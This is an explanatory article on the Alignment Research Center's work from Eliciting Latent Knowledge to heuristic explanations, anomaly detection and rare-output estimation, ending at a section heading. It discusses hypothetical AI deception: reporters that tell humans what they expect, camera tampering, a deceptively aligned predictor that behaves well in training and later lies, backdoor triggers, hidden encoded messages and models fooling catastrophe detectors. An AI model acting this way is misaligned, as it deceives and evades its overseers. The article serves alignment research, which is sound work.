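# The Alignment Research Center's move from Eliciting Latent Knowledge to heuristic explanations

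## Eliciting latent knowledge: the 2021 problem and the 2022 prize

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A model trained to predict or to act may pick up facts about the world that its outputs do not reveal. The problem is how to train it to report those facts on request, including when no human could check the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation around the researcher Paul Christiano, posed the problem in this form in a December 2021 report and has kept it among its goals since. From 2022, ARC's theory team worked mostly on a mathematical account of what it means to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. This work looks quite different from ELK, but it grew out of one proposal in an appendix to the 2021 report.

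### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) built most of their argument on one toy example, the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. Nobody knows how to operate all the actuators well, so an AI system does it. The system's core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Humans rate the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure tries many action sequences and executes one whose predicted video rates well.

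Humans rate only the video, so an action sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, can look as good as one that protects the diamond. Extra cameras help up to a point, but ARC did not want to rely on them, because an owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own security system is already in a bad position.

There is some hope because the predictor must have taken the tampering into account. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one, something in its internal computation must reflect the theft. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" therefore adds a second output to the network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in plain language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. ARC considered only questions that a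 human understands and whose right answers involve no borderline judgement. It had no formal definition of what it means for a model to "know" something, only a list of signs, such as that some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact and that tracking it improves the model's predictions. ARC thought the definition could wait because the proposals it examined all failed in cases where hardly anyone would dispute that the model knew.

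The obvious way to train a reporter is with labelled examples. A weak AI runs the vault, so that any tampering is crude enough for people to spot. People answer questions about what happened, and the reporter is trained to match their answers. Even if there were 10,000 such cases and people were right every time, two very different reporters would fit the data perfectly.

One possible reporter is the direct translator, which puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, the translator can search those points for the diamond and answer "inside the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The other is the human simulator, which uses only the actions and the predicted video, and answers with what a person watching would conclude. That conclusion is correct in all 10,000 cases, so both reporters score 100% and the data doesn't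 favour either. Then the strong AI takes over the vault and finds a trick that no human would notice. The translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the simulator answers that it is safe, so with the simulator the search procedure again scores well for fooling people.

Labeling errors favor the simulator over the translator. If five of the 10,000 labels are wrong, the simulator reproduces the errors and still scores 100%, while the translator scores 99.95%. Christiano and colleagues set this problem aside because they saw several plausible ways to reduce the error rate and thought the deeper problem was that the two tie even when every label is correct.

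### Builder against breaker

ARC treats the problem as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a conceivable world, however unlikely, where that strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder then either shows that the breaker's world makes no sense or proposes a new strategy. In most of the report's examples, the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows mark what depends on what, with probabilities attached. ARC did not expect a real network to be so tidy, but a strategy that fails even in this simple case is not a worst-case solution. ARC also required that training the system with any solution take only a little more computation than training it without one.

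They set the bar this high because they feared that a method that works on human-level systems could fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another. The approach was also practical, because a researcher can reject many ideas on paper in the time it takes to implement one. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges in its account of its methods that it may miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models. For example, if real networks represent things like diamonds in some simple way, a method that relied on this would work, but the researchers would have rejected it in the game.

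In the report, the builder's early proposals are all ways to get better data. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the case using their knowledge of what they did. A reporter that simulates the observer would get some of these labels wrong. But a reporter could instead simulate a more thorough observer who checks for every software vulnerability the operator could have thought of. It would get the labels right and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows. The builder can then give the humans AI assistants to help them learn the physics. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its error, may acquire knowledge far more efficiently than any process that humans can follow. In that case, humans with limited resources could not learn everything the predictor knows.

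*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* then turns to penalties on the reporter's internal workings, starting with complexity. The simulator has to contain an entire model of how humans reason about the world, whereas the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, so a penalty on complicated reporters should favour the translator. The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's size depends only on the human model, so it stays fixed, while the dictionary may grow without any obvious limit as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones. For example, if the predictor works in terms of fields and particles, the translator needs a long dictionary to report how many people are in a room. Past some point the simulator is simpler than the translator, and the penalty favours the simulator instead.

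A penalty on slow reporters is a little more promising. To answer even one question, the simulator has to infer what a human would make of the whole video, while the translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. The breaker's counterexample works only if the human-style inference takes little computation, at least on the questions that come up in training. Some inference problems are certainly hard, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, but those could stump both reporters equally and so give the translator no advantage. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" leaves the idea open, since some clever set of questions might make honesty the faster policy.

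A variant of the speed penalty penalises reporters that wait for the late stages of the predictor's computation, since the predictor presumably computes that a theft happens before it computes what the camera will show at the end. This variant has a neater counterexample, in which a careful robber tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever notice. Once the tampering succeeds, what the human will believe is settled, even though the robber may still not go through with the theft. A reporter can stop as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that the human will believe it is. It then answers that the diamond is safe, and it finishes sooner than the honest reporter.

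The penalties could still be useful. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says that if its authors had a powerful AI and little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different penalties and treat an action as problematic if even one of the reporters flagged tampering. They expected this to improve safety considerably, though not for systems that had learned to run their own internal searches and optimisations.

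### Where the consistency comes from

The remaining strategy compares a reporter's answers across many situations. In one example, the vault's AI has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that everything looks fine. Some action sequences contain an innocent-looking step, such as repeated access to one location in memory, that helps to corrupt the camera. When that step is present, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering, while a human, who sees nothing special in the step, still puts the chance at 1%.

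The diamond will then look safe in about half of the predicted videos. A human simulator treats tampering and a successful defence as equally good explanations of such a video, so over many runs it reports tampering 25% of the time and a safe diamond 25% of the time. It reports both together in only 0.5% of runs, compared with about 6% if the two were independent. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of runs, a safe diamond in 1%, and both in 0.5%, as expected for independent events. The builder can therefore penalise the negative correlation between the simulator's two reports.

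The breaker responds with a reporter that starts from the human simulator, looks for these fingerprints, and adjusts its answers to remove them. If the predictor is big enough, even this may be easier than translating. The authors thought this argument was "very far from watertight".

These consistency checks test only the answers. The proposal that ARC kept, and later made the centre of its programme, is to ask why the answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to be there at minute 11, and either reporter could give answers that fit this expectation. Running the whole model on many inputs can confirm the pattern, but that amounts to accepting it "just because". There may also be a much shorter explanation. If one neuron represents the diamond's presence at minute 10, another represents its presence at minute 11, and a large weight connects them, then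 that weight explains much of the pattern.

Christiano and colleagues expected the two reporters to be consistent for different reasons. A good predictor must have internal structure that corresponds to how diamonds behave, and the direct translator is consistent because it exposes that structure. The human simulator is consistent largely because it searches for a consistent story. So one could train a reporter together with an explanation of its consistency, and prefer pairs in which the explanation is simple or lies in the predictor rather than the reporter.

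They also sketched a more philosophical version, which tests the hypothesis that the predictor and the human are reasoning about the same reality and that the reporter matches up their concepts correctly. The test compares the probability of finding this particular reason for consistency if the hypothesis is true with the probability of finding it for a reporter picked at random. They would accept the reporter if the ratio of the first to the second is large enough to outweigh the hypothesis's low prior probability. A human simulator should fail this test because its internal search for a consistent story already explains the consistency, which leaves little evidence for the hypothesis.

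This was probably the approach that excited the authors most, but they admitted that it was vague and that they had no good answer to what a reason is. They also had no clear counterexample, but that is weak support, since a breaker can hardly construct one until the builder commits to an algorithm. Christiano put the chance that ELK has any worst-case solution at perhaps 50%.

### The prize

In January 2022 ARC opened the game to the public. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry received by 15 February could win between $5,000 and $50,000. Entries had to survive every counterexample ARC had published so far, even if they did not solve ELK. A breaker would then need to assume something new about the world to defeat them. The top award was for ideas that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC listed nine features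 of the hostile world that entrants should assume. For example, the dictionary between the two models can be arbitrarily complex, and undetectable tampering need not resemble the detectable kind in any way a human could recognise. ARC also warned that better data alone would probably not be enough, and that a winning strategy would likely have to "open up the black box".

Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find possible hires for ARC, which then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu. (Ajeya Cotra, the report's third author, worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.) ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that an early round drew 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000. The largest award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. Jacob Hilton, who later joined ARC, won $10,000 for one proposal and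 shared $5,000 for another. Karnofsky's own entries would have earned $15,000, but his board seat made him ineligible.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports a final count of 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, all well below the advertised maximum, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

The largest group of prize-winning entries tried to make the reporter useful to a second AI. For example, the second AI might have to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, and the reporter would be rewarded when the guess was good. Honest answers should carry a lot of usable information, but a reporter could also convey information in code, by varying its phrasing or, if the rules forbid that, by making claims that nobody can check. What it claims is happening on the dark side of the moon could encode whatever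 the second AI needs. That example is easy to exclude, but whenever tampering is possible, observation leaves many details undetermined, including whether tampering occurred.

Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should change smoothly when the world changes smoothly. In a series of scenarios, a thief puts up a false screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames and no viewer could catch it. The translator gives nearly the same answer throughout, while the simulator flips from "stolen" to "safe" when the trick becomes invisible. However, it is hard to tell from inside the predictor whether a change in the world is small. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely alters its internal state but completely changes what that state means, so honest answers would jump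 as well.

Other entrants proposed training a series of reporters alongside increasingly strong predictors. A weak predictor might be easy to translate honestly, and each later step would need only a small update. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that adds a second, unrelated way of modelling the world partway through the series. The honest reporter must then learn to translate the entire new model at once, and it may be simpler to add a human simulator for that part. ARC also found counterexamples to the remaining families of proposals. These proposals included limiting how much of the predictor the reporter could see, compressing the predictor's state, and using the reporter to make hypothetical changes inside the predictor, then checking whether the results looked plausible.

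The number and quality of the entries surprised the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. Most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and independent proposals converged more than it had expected. That may be because there are few natural ideas to find. The contest's rules could also have produced some of the convergence, since every entrant started from the same report and the same nine assumptions. The families of proposals that ARC wrote up covered about 90% of the submissions, and none of those families addressed what a reason for consistency is.

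## Why ARC turned to explanations in 2022, and how it tried to formalise them

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), Christiano wrote that ARC had moved within a year to working almost entirely on the reasons for consistency, the 2021 report's top candidate for a solution. ARC now planned to start by finding an explanation of the predictor's outputs on cases where the diamond really is safe, rather than by training a reporter. It would then check whether the same explanation holds on a new case.

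A predicted video of an undisturbed diamond is a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels have to fit together, several cameras have to agree, and the diamond has to look the same from one minute to the next. Christiano wanted an explanation of why the model predicts this pattern that refers only to the weights and the inputs, and not to training having rewarded accuracy, because the weights alone determine what the model computes. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms.

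If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the video looks the same, but the usual explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms did not stay stable. The explanation still fails if the fake is correct to the last atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, whereas here a very large disturbance happened to put everything back as it was. Christiano suspected that a robber cannot steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera for the normal reason, and that one could almost define "not stealing the diamond" this way.

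Christiano called the general problem mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD): flagging an input on which a model gives a familiar output for an unusual internal reason, even if the input looks ordinary. He hoped that MAD would also help with deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training because that serves a different goal, which it pursues once it can. His example is a video predictor that wants paperclips. It predicts accurately in training in order to survive, then later gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. During training, changes in its predictions come from changes in its beliefs about the world, whereas the later false predictions come from a change in strategy. If a detector can distinguish these causes, the developers can shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged input. Christiano conceded that this may not be enough if even a brief shutdown causes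 a catastrophe, or if nobody can judge the flagged case.

### The anomaly test

A real explanation will combine many mechanisms, and some tampering may have slipped into the training data, so Christiano's test allows for both. In the simplest version, the reasons are separate and each has a weight, the share of cases it accounts for. Suppose the diamond appears safe because nobody tries to steal it (0.6), because a lock stops the thief (0.3995), or because someone tampers with the camera (0.0005). The developers can't tell which reasons are bad, but they prepared the data carefully enough to believe that the bad ones add up to less than 0.001. So they accept any set of reasons whose weights add up to at least 0.999 as a candidate for the full set of good reasons.

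Without tampering, the remaining reasons cover 0.9995, which is enough for a candidate set. Leaving out the lock reduces coverage to 0.6005, and leaving out the absence of thieves reduces it to 0.4, so a candidate set can leave out only tampering. On a new input, the test uses the candidate set that explains the diamond's safe appearance least well. If the diamond appears safe only because of tampering, the set without tampering explains none of that appearance and the test flags the case. If the lock stopped a thief, the case passes because every candidate set includes the lock.

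The test's results depend on the tolerance. If the developers had chosen 0.0001, no candidate set could leave out tampering, and the test would miss it. At 0.4, a candidate set could leave out the lock, and the test would flag an honest case. Explanations with very many parts can also cause false alarms. If a billion equally important mechanisms keep the diamond in view and the tolerance is one in a billion, a candidate set can leave out any one of them, so a case that relies on a single mechanism looks just like tampering. Christiano thought such errors could be managed by lowering the tolerance, or by asking the AI for plans whose mix of reasons resembles the mix in training.

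The test also requires that the parts of an explanation be general mechanisms, like the terms of a sum. If a candidate set could leave out individual cases, it could exclude any one of them while losing almost nothing, and the test would flag every case.

### Honest but new

Christiano pointed out a worse kind of false alarm. If nobody attempts a theft in the training data, a clever trap for robbers plays no part in the normal explanation. An AI that later invents such a trap is flagged just like one that tampers with the camera, even though the owner may have bought the AI for this kind of ingenuity. A reader called Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's forum copy of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), argued that the typical important case is more like this one.

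Christiano had partial answers. An AI limited to familiar mechanisms may still find plans that no human could understand, as long as the diamond stays on camera for the usual reason. For deceptive alignment, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people look at it. ELK is more demanding because the method has to work in unfamiliar situations.

His main remedy uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If a trap stops the robber, the diamond is safe, which explains both readings. If the robber tampers with both sensors, the readings still agree, but not because the diamond is safe. The modified test considers explanations that cover nearly all of the agreement between the sensors in training and also account for each reading separately on the new input. It picks the one that explains the least of the sensors' agreement on the new input.

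In the trap case, any such explanation must include the link from the trap to the diamond's safety, because it could not account for the separate readings without it. It must also include the link from the diamond's safety to the sensors' agreement, because that link explains the training data. Together, the two links explain the agreement on the new input, so the test does not flag the trap. In the tampering case, an explanation can include the robber's effect on each sensor but leave out the fact that these effects make the sensors agree. The agreement is then unexplained, so the test flags the case. Whether this works depends on what explanations look like in detail, and ARC had mostly set the question aside until it knew that.

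In late 2022, ARC was working on three theoretical problems: defining an explanation, using explanations to detect anomalies, and finding explanations inside a model. The definition had occupied much of the year and now took about a third of ARC's research. Anomaly detection took another third. To study anomaly detection, the team used backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally on clean inputs but might, for example, produce a very large number when an input contains a hidden trigger. The detector is given the input and must determine whether the trigger caused the output. Christiano also recommended this task to other researchers because it is easy to set up in tiny models and to score. Others have since run related tests. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), for example, used deliberately modified datasets.

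Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would prove impossible, by ARC's plan or any other. He was still optimistic, partly because ARC had plausible methods, which learn features of the model and then work backwards through it. Where those methods failed, gradient descent also seemed unable to learn the honest reporter, even from correct labels, so perhaps no approach to ELK could succeed there. And if finding explanations turned out to be the only obstacle, ARC would have reduced ELK to a purely algorithmic problem. The point about gradient descent supports choosing this approach over its rivals, but doesn't suggest that ELK has a solution.

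### The presumption of independence

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) tried to define an explanation. Researchers already had two ways to study a network beyond running it on examples. Interpretability tries to help people understand the network, but it may fail if the network works in a way people can't follow. Formal verification produces proofs that a machine can check, but proving even simple properties of very small models may be infeasible. The paper proposes arguments that a machine can check but give only a best guess, which later arguments may overturn.

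Proof is demanding because it has to rule out even correlations that nobody has thought of. Suppose a complicated function assigns 0 or 1 to each whole number with no apparent pattern. After the first 100 numbers, the share assigned 1 so far almost certainly stays above 1%. But a proof would need the function to have some special structure, and if it has none, the statement may be true but unprovable. Similarly, proving that an estimate for a large physical system is accurate would in effect require proving that complex life rarely evolves in it.

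People make good estimates in such cases anyway, often by presuming independence. If they know the probability of A and of B but nothing about how the two are related, they multiply the probabilities, and they revise the result if someone points out a connection. The mathematician Terence Tao had described this rule in 2012, and the paper was an attempt to make it precise.

Its leading example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. If whether x is prime is independent of whether x + 2 is prime, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln x)². Integrating this from 2 to one million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs.

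The two events are related, however. If x is odd, so is x + 2, so the chance that neither is divisible by 2 is 1/2 rather than 1/4, which doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 lowers it by a quarter, because independence gives a 4/9 chance that neither number is divisible by 3, but this happens only when x leaves a remainder of 2, which is a third of the time. Each larger prime lowers the estimate a little more. Together the corrections multiply the first estimate by about 1.32, giving about 8,250 pairs. The true count, according to PrimePages' *Twin Primes*, is 8,169, so the corrected estimate is about 1% too high and the uncorrected one more than 23% too low. Dubner's *Twin Prime Statistics* (2005) presents evidence that the corrected formula stays accurate up to 10^600.

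The same reasoning predicts infinitely many twin primes, which is much harder to prove. In September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Weijie Su announced an AI-assisted proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, down from 246, the bound since 2014. He told Han (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that a proof of the twin prime conjecture was still far off.

An overlooked connection can ruin an estimate. Without the corrections, the method also predicts, with probability 1, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1. But 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The stated probability accounts for chance but not for the risk that someone has missed a connection.

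Sometimes the connection is hard to see. Presuming independence suggests that a³ + b³ = c³ has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, with about three among numbers up to a million. The equation has none, because every large solution would have to come from a smaller one. The heuristic works better for a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, where it predicts infinitely many rare solutions. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none, but Noam Elkies found one in 1988.

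Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of them. They warned against taking the figure too seriously because, without a formal standard, they could not check their own judgement for bias or test how often equally convincing arguments lead to false conclusions.

### Heuristic estimators

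A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and returns a verdict only if the proof is valid. The paper's counterpart is a heuristic estimator, which takes a formally defined quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and always returns a best estimate. It takes a set because no single heuristic argument is conclusive.

For example, let A and B be independent random quantities with mean zero and variances 2 and 1. Define X = A + B and Y = A − B, which also have mean zero. An estimator given no argument should presume that X and Y are independent and estimate the mean of their product, E[XY], as 0. Someone then points out that X and Y are built from the same terms. Multiplying out gives XY = A² − B², whose mean is 2 − 1 = 1, so the estimate should change to 1.

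The authors asked for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Given the same arguments, the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- If there is a proof that X is never negative, there is a matching argument that keeps the estimate at zero or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- An irrelevant argument changes nothing.
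- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

The conditions on irrelevance and independence are informal, because nobody had defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think". The list still excludes some simple estimators, such as one that takes the midpoint between the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound that anyone has proved. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove more than that, this estimator gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/2, so the probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1. ARC knew of no estimator with all six properties.

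For ELK, the estimator also has to show why a quantity has its value. If a circuit outputs 1 on all of 1,000 random inputs, that is better evidence that it nearly always outputs 1 than any heuristic argument, which could be wrong because it overlooked a connection. But the result would be the same if someone had scrambled the circuit's structure without changing its outputs, so it reveals nothing about the mechanism. Christiano and colleagues wanted "deductive" estimators, which work forward from the circuit's definition as a proof does, but they could not define how these differ from sampling. Banning randomness doesn't capture the difference, since a fixed list of random-looking inputs would work as well as a random sample.

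Sampling also works poorly for rare events. Distinguishing a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512 would take about 2^256 samples, while an argument about the circuit's structure might let us distinguish them quickly. This gave ARC a second use for heuristic arguments, which was to estimate the risk of failures too rare to turn up in testing.

Some proofs explain little. One can prove that a circuit always outputs 1 by trying every input, but it is still just as surprising that every input gives 1. ARC suggested scoring an explanation by how likely it makes the result, with a penalty for length, but regarded the exact formula as a placeholder.

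### Cumulant propagation

ARC's best attempt at an estimator works on arithmetic circuits, which are fixed sequences of additions and multiplications applied to random inputs. The crudest version tracks only the mean of each intermediate value. This works for sums but can be badly wrong for products. If z has mean 0 and variance 1, the estimate for z² is 0 × 0 = 0, while the true mean is 1.

A better version also tracks covariances, which measure how much two values vary together. The covariance of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]. In the example with A and B, mechanically applying the rule for sums gives the correction, Cov(X, Y) = Cov(A, A) − Cov(A, B) + Cov(B, A) − Cov(B, B) = 2 − 0 + 0 − 1 = 1.

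Cumulants extend this to larger groups of variables. The joint cumulant of a group is the part of the mean of their product that smaller groups do not account for. For one variable it is the mean, and for two it is the covariance. For three variables, writing κ for the joint cumulant,

E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + Cov(X, Y)E[Z] + Cov(X, Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z)E[X] + κ(X, Y, Z).

If nobody has given a reason for a three-way interaction, the estimator sets κ(X, Y, Z) to zero. This generalises the presumption of independence, because the estimator still uses the known relationships and presumes that there are no others.

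Cumulant propagation works through a circuit one step at a time, computing the cumulants of each new value from those of earlier values. An argument is a list of groups of values whose cumulants are worth tracking, and the procedure treats all other cumulants as zero. It combines two people's arguments by merging their lists. A good list can save a lot of computation, since tracking every large group may take exponential time. ARC wrote that higher cumulants kept improving its estimates in practice, but published no experiments. It later adapted the method to neural networks.

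Cumulant propagation has all the properties on the list except respect for proofs. For example, suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of X with Y and of Y with Z is 0.9, and nobody has tracked the covariance of X with Z. If the missing covariance is set to zero, the estimate for the mean of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, though the mean of a square can't be negative. X and Z are both strongly correlated with Y, so they must be correlated with each other. Using 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance raises the estimate to 0.42.

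With covariances alone, one can always repair the negative estimates using modestly more computing time. For higher cumulants, ARC knew of no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown. Replacing negative estimates with zero would throw away information and could violate the rule for sums. The same fault seemed to explain why the method gave logic circuits probabilities below 0 or above 1. Finding an estimator without these defects was ARC's priority for this part of the work.

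### Misleading arguments

Even with a better estimator, a valid argument could make an estimate worse, a problem that proofs do not have. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. Someone proves that A is 1, and the estimate rises to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the argument has doubled the error from 1 to 2. A dishonest adviser can do this on purpose by presenting only the terms that move the estimate in one direction.

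Letting two advisers argue against each other does not always help. One of the paper's examples is an infinite sum with slowly shrinking weights, in which each term is twice its weight with probability 1/3 and minus its weight otherwise. The sum is almost certainly finite, but an adviser who wants a high estimate can present the positive terms, and the opponent can answer each with only one negative term, so the estimate grows without limit. In another example, the estimate never settles even though the answer provably lies between −1 and 1.

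Christiano and colleagues thought only badly behaved quantities like these had this problem. They wrote that if ordinary quantities had it too, it would "call into question the entire project of formalizing heuristic arguments".

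## From heuristic arguments to predicting neural networks, 2023 to 2026

In 2022 ARC had only a placeholder formula for comparing explanations of a network. Jacob Hilton's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposed a replacement, surprise accounting, in June 2024. Hilton started from work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who had proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer (the type of network behind language models). Checking every input gave the tightest bound but the longest proof. Shorter proofs relied on the network's structure and gave looser bounds, because a proof must allow for the worst case in every interaction between the network's parts, even those that hardly matter. Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same model that estimated these interactions instead, and his accuracy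 estimates were much closer to the true value.

### Counting surprise

Surprise accounting scores an explanation by adding two quantities, both in bits, and a lower total means a better explanation. The first is the surprise in the explanation itself, or how many things had to turn out a certain way for no apparent reason. The second is the surprise that remains, or how unlikely the behaviour would still be for someone who knew only the explanation. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise.

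Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The same inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
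| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is treated as a coin flip that came up TRUE. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three quarters of the time, so knowing the final gate cuts the surprise to log₂(1/0.75) bits per input. The NOT gates follow a pattern across 15 matching pairs of connections in the two halves, and including it adds 15 bits to the explanation. The pattern makes the two halves slightly anticorrelated and raises the chance of TRUE to 0.78125, which reduces the total surprise by barely more than the 15 bits added. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Including this adds another 7 bits and completes the explanation, because it shows that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, so one of the two must be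 TRUE.

Hilton suggested deciding when to stop looking for a better explanation by comparing the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. He had built this circuit by choosing the top half at random and negating it, so he had no reason to expect a better explanation. For a trained network, the relevant optimisation is the training. If a network has memorised a list of facts, a lookup table can be a good enough explanation, provided that no other explanation has a lower total. ARC hoped to find explanations automatically by adjusting their parameters with gradient descent while the model was training. The method was still informal, and many details were missing.

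### One kind of explanation, two uses

In October 2024, Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* described how the parts of the programme fitted together. Explanations were meant to serve two goals. The first was still ELK, for which MAD remained the favoured method. The second was alignment robustness, meaning that a system keeps trying to do what its operators want even on inputs unlike those it trained on. Deceptive alignment is the standard example of a robustness failure.

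MAD might also help with robustness, but low probability estimation (LPE) was the more direct route. LPE means estimating how often a model does something too rare to turn up in random samples. The obvious method, searching for an input that triggers the behaviour, can be infeasible, for example if the trigger depends on a cryptographic hash, a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. One can still estimate how often the trigger occurs by treating the hash's output as random. ARC could then choose models for which it found no explanation of how they might behave catastrophically, even hypothetically.

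*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested LPE on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a random input would make a particular token (a word or piece of a word) the model's top prediction. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Two methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the token more likely, then reweights the results to correct for the search. Two others fitted a probability distribution to the model's final activations or outputs and extrapolated. The better of these, quadratic logit decomposition, split each activation into two parts and recombined the parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turned n samples into n² artificial ones. Importance sampling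 performed best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition, and the simpler extrapolation method did only slightly better than guessing a constant. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because it doesn't need to find an input that triggers the output, and because training against an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, which developers already use.

The ranking is less settled than it looked. Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used a measure that needs no such adjustment. It found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens and that quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate. It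 also found that the order of the methods depended on how heavily the measure penalized underestimates.

Both uses assume that there is an explanation to find. ARC calls this belief the no-coincidence principle, which holds that every surprising regularity in a formal system has an explanation not much longer than its statement. In 2025 ARC proposed a computational version, taking up Timothy Gowers's question of why mathematicians sometimes think an unproved statement is probably true. It concerns reversible circuits, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. Some of these circuits map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits but never map a string ending in n zeros to a string that also ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and a random circuit should send about one in 2ⁿ of them to such an output, so avoiding all of them would be an enormous coincidence.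 ARC conjectured that there is an efficient checker that takes a circuit and a piece of advice. For every circuit with this property, some reasonably short advice makes the checker accept, while for 99% of random circuits no advice does. The checker may be wrong about the remaining 1%, so the advice can be weaker than a proof.

### The case for beating random sampling

After the transformer experiments, ARC went back to simpler networks. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) also said that a problem with the earlier theory was that when ARC proposed a formal requirement for explanations, it was hard to see why that particular requirement was necessary. ARC now judged an explanation by whether it let an algorithm estimate a network's behaviour at least as well as random sampling does.

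*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) motivated this test with a simple alignment scheme. Developers build a catastrophe detector, which classifies each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. They look for a distribution of inputs that makes catastrophes as likely as possible, while training the model to make them as unlikely as possible. The scheme has two main difficulties. First, a model smarter than the detector might fool it. ARC still hoped to use MAD here, by also training the model against outputs that seem safe for an unusual reason. Second, the scheme needs the probability of a catastrophe, and random sampling is extremely slow at estimating it when catastrophes are rare.

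Suppose, however, that the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold, and that the system's structure shows they are independent. If each holds one time in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing one catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about three million are enough to roughly estimate each condition's probability.

Hilton gave a more concrete example, a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake news articles from 2032, but a capable model may spot an inconsistency, such as an implausible president. With a good estimator, testers could instead randomise the details they were unsure of. The estimator might find, say, three neurons that each check one detail and together trigger the bad behaviour. It could then estimate how often all three would fire at once, even if nobody could write an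 article that fooled the model.

### The matching sampling principle

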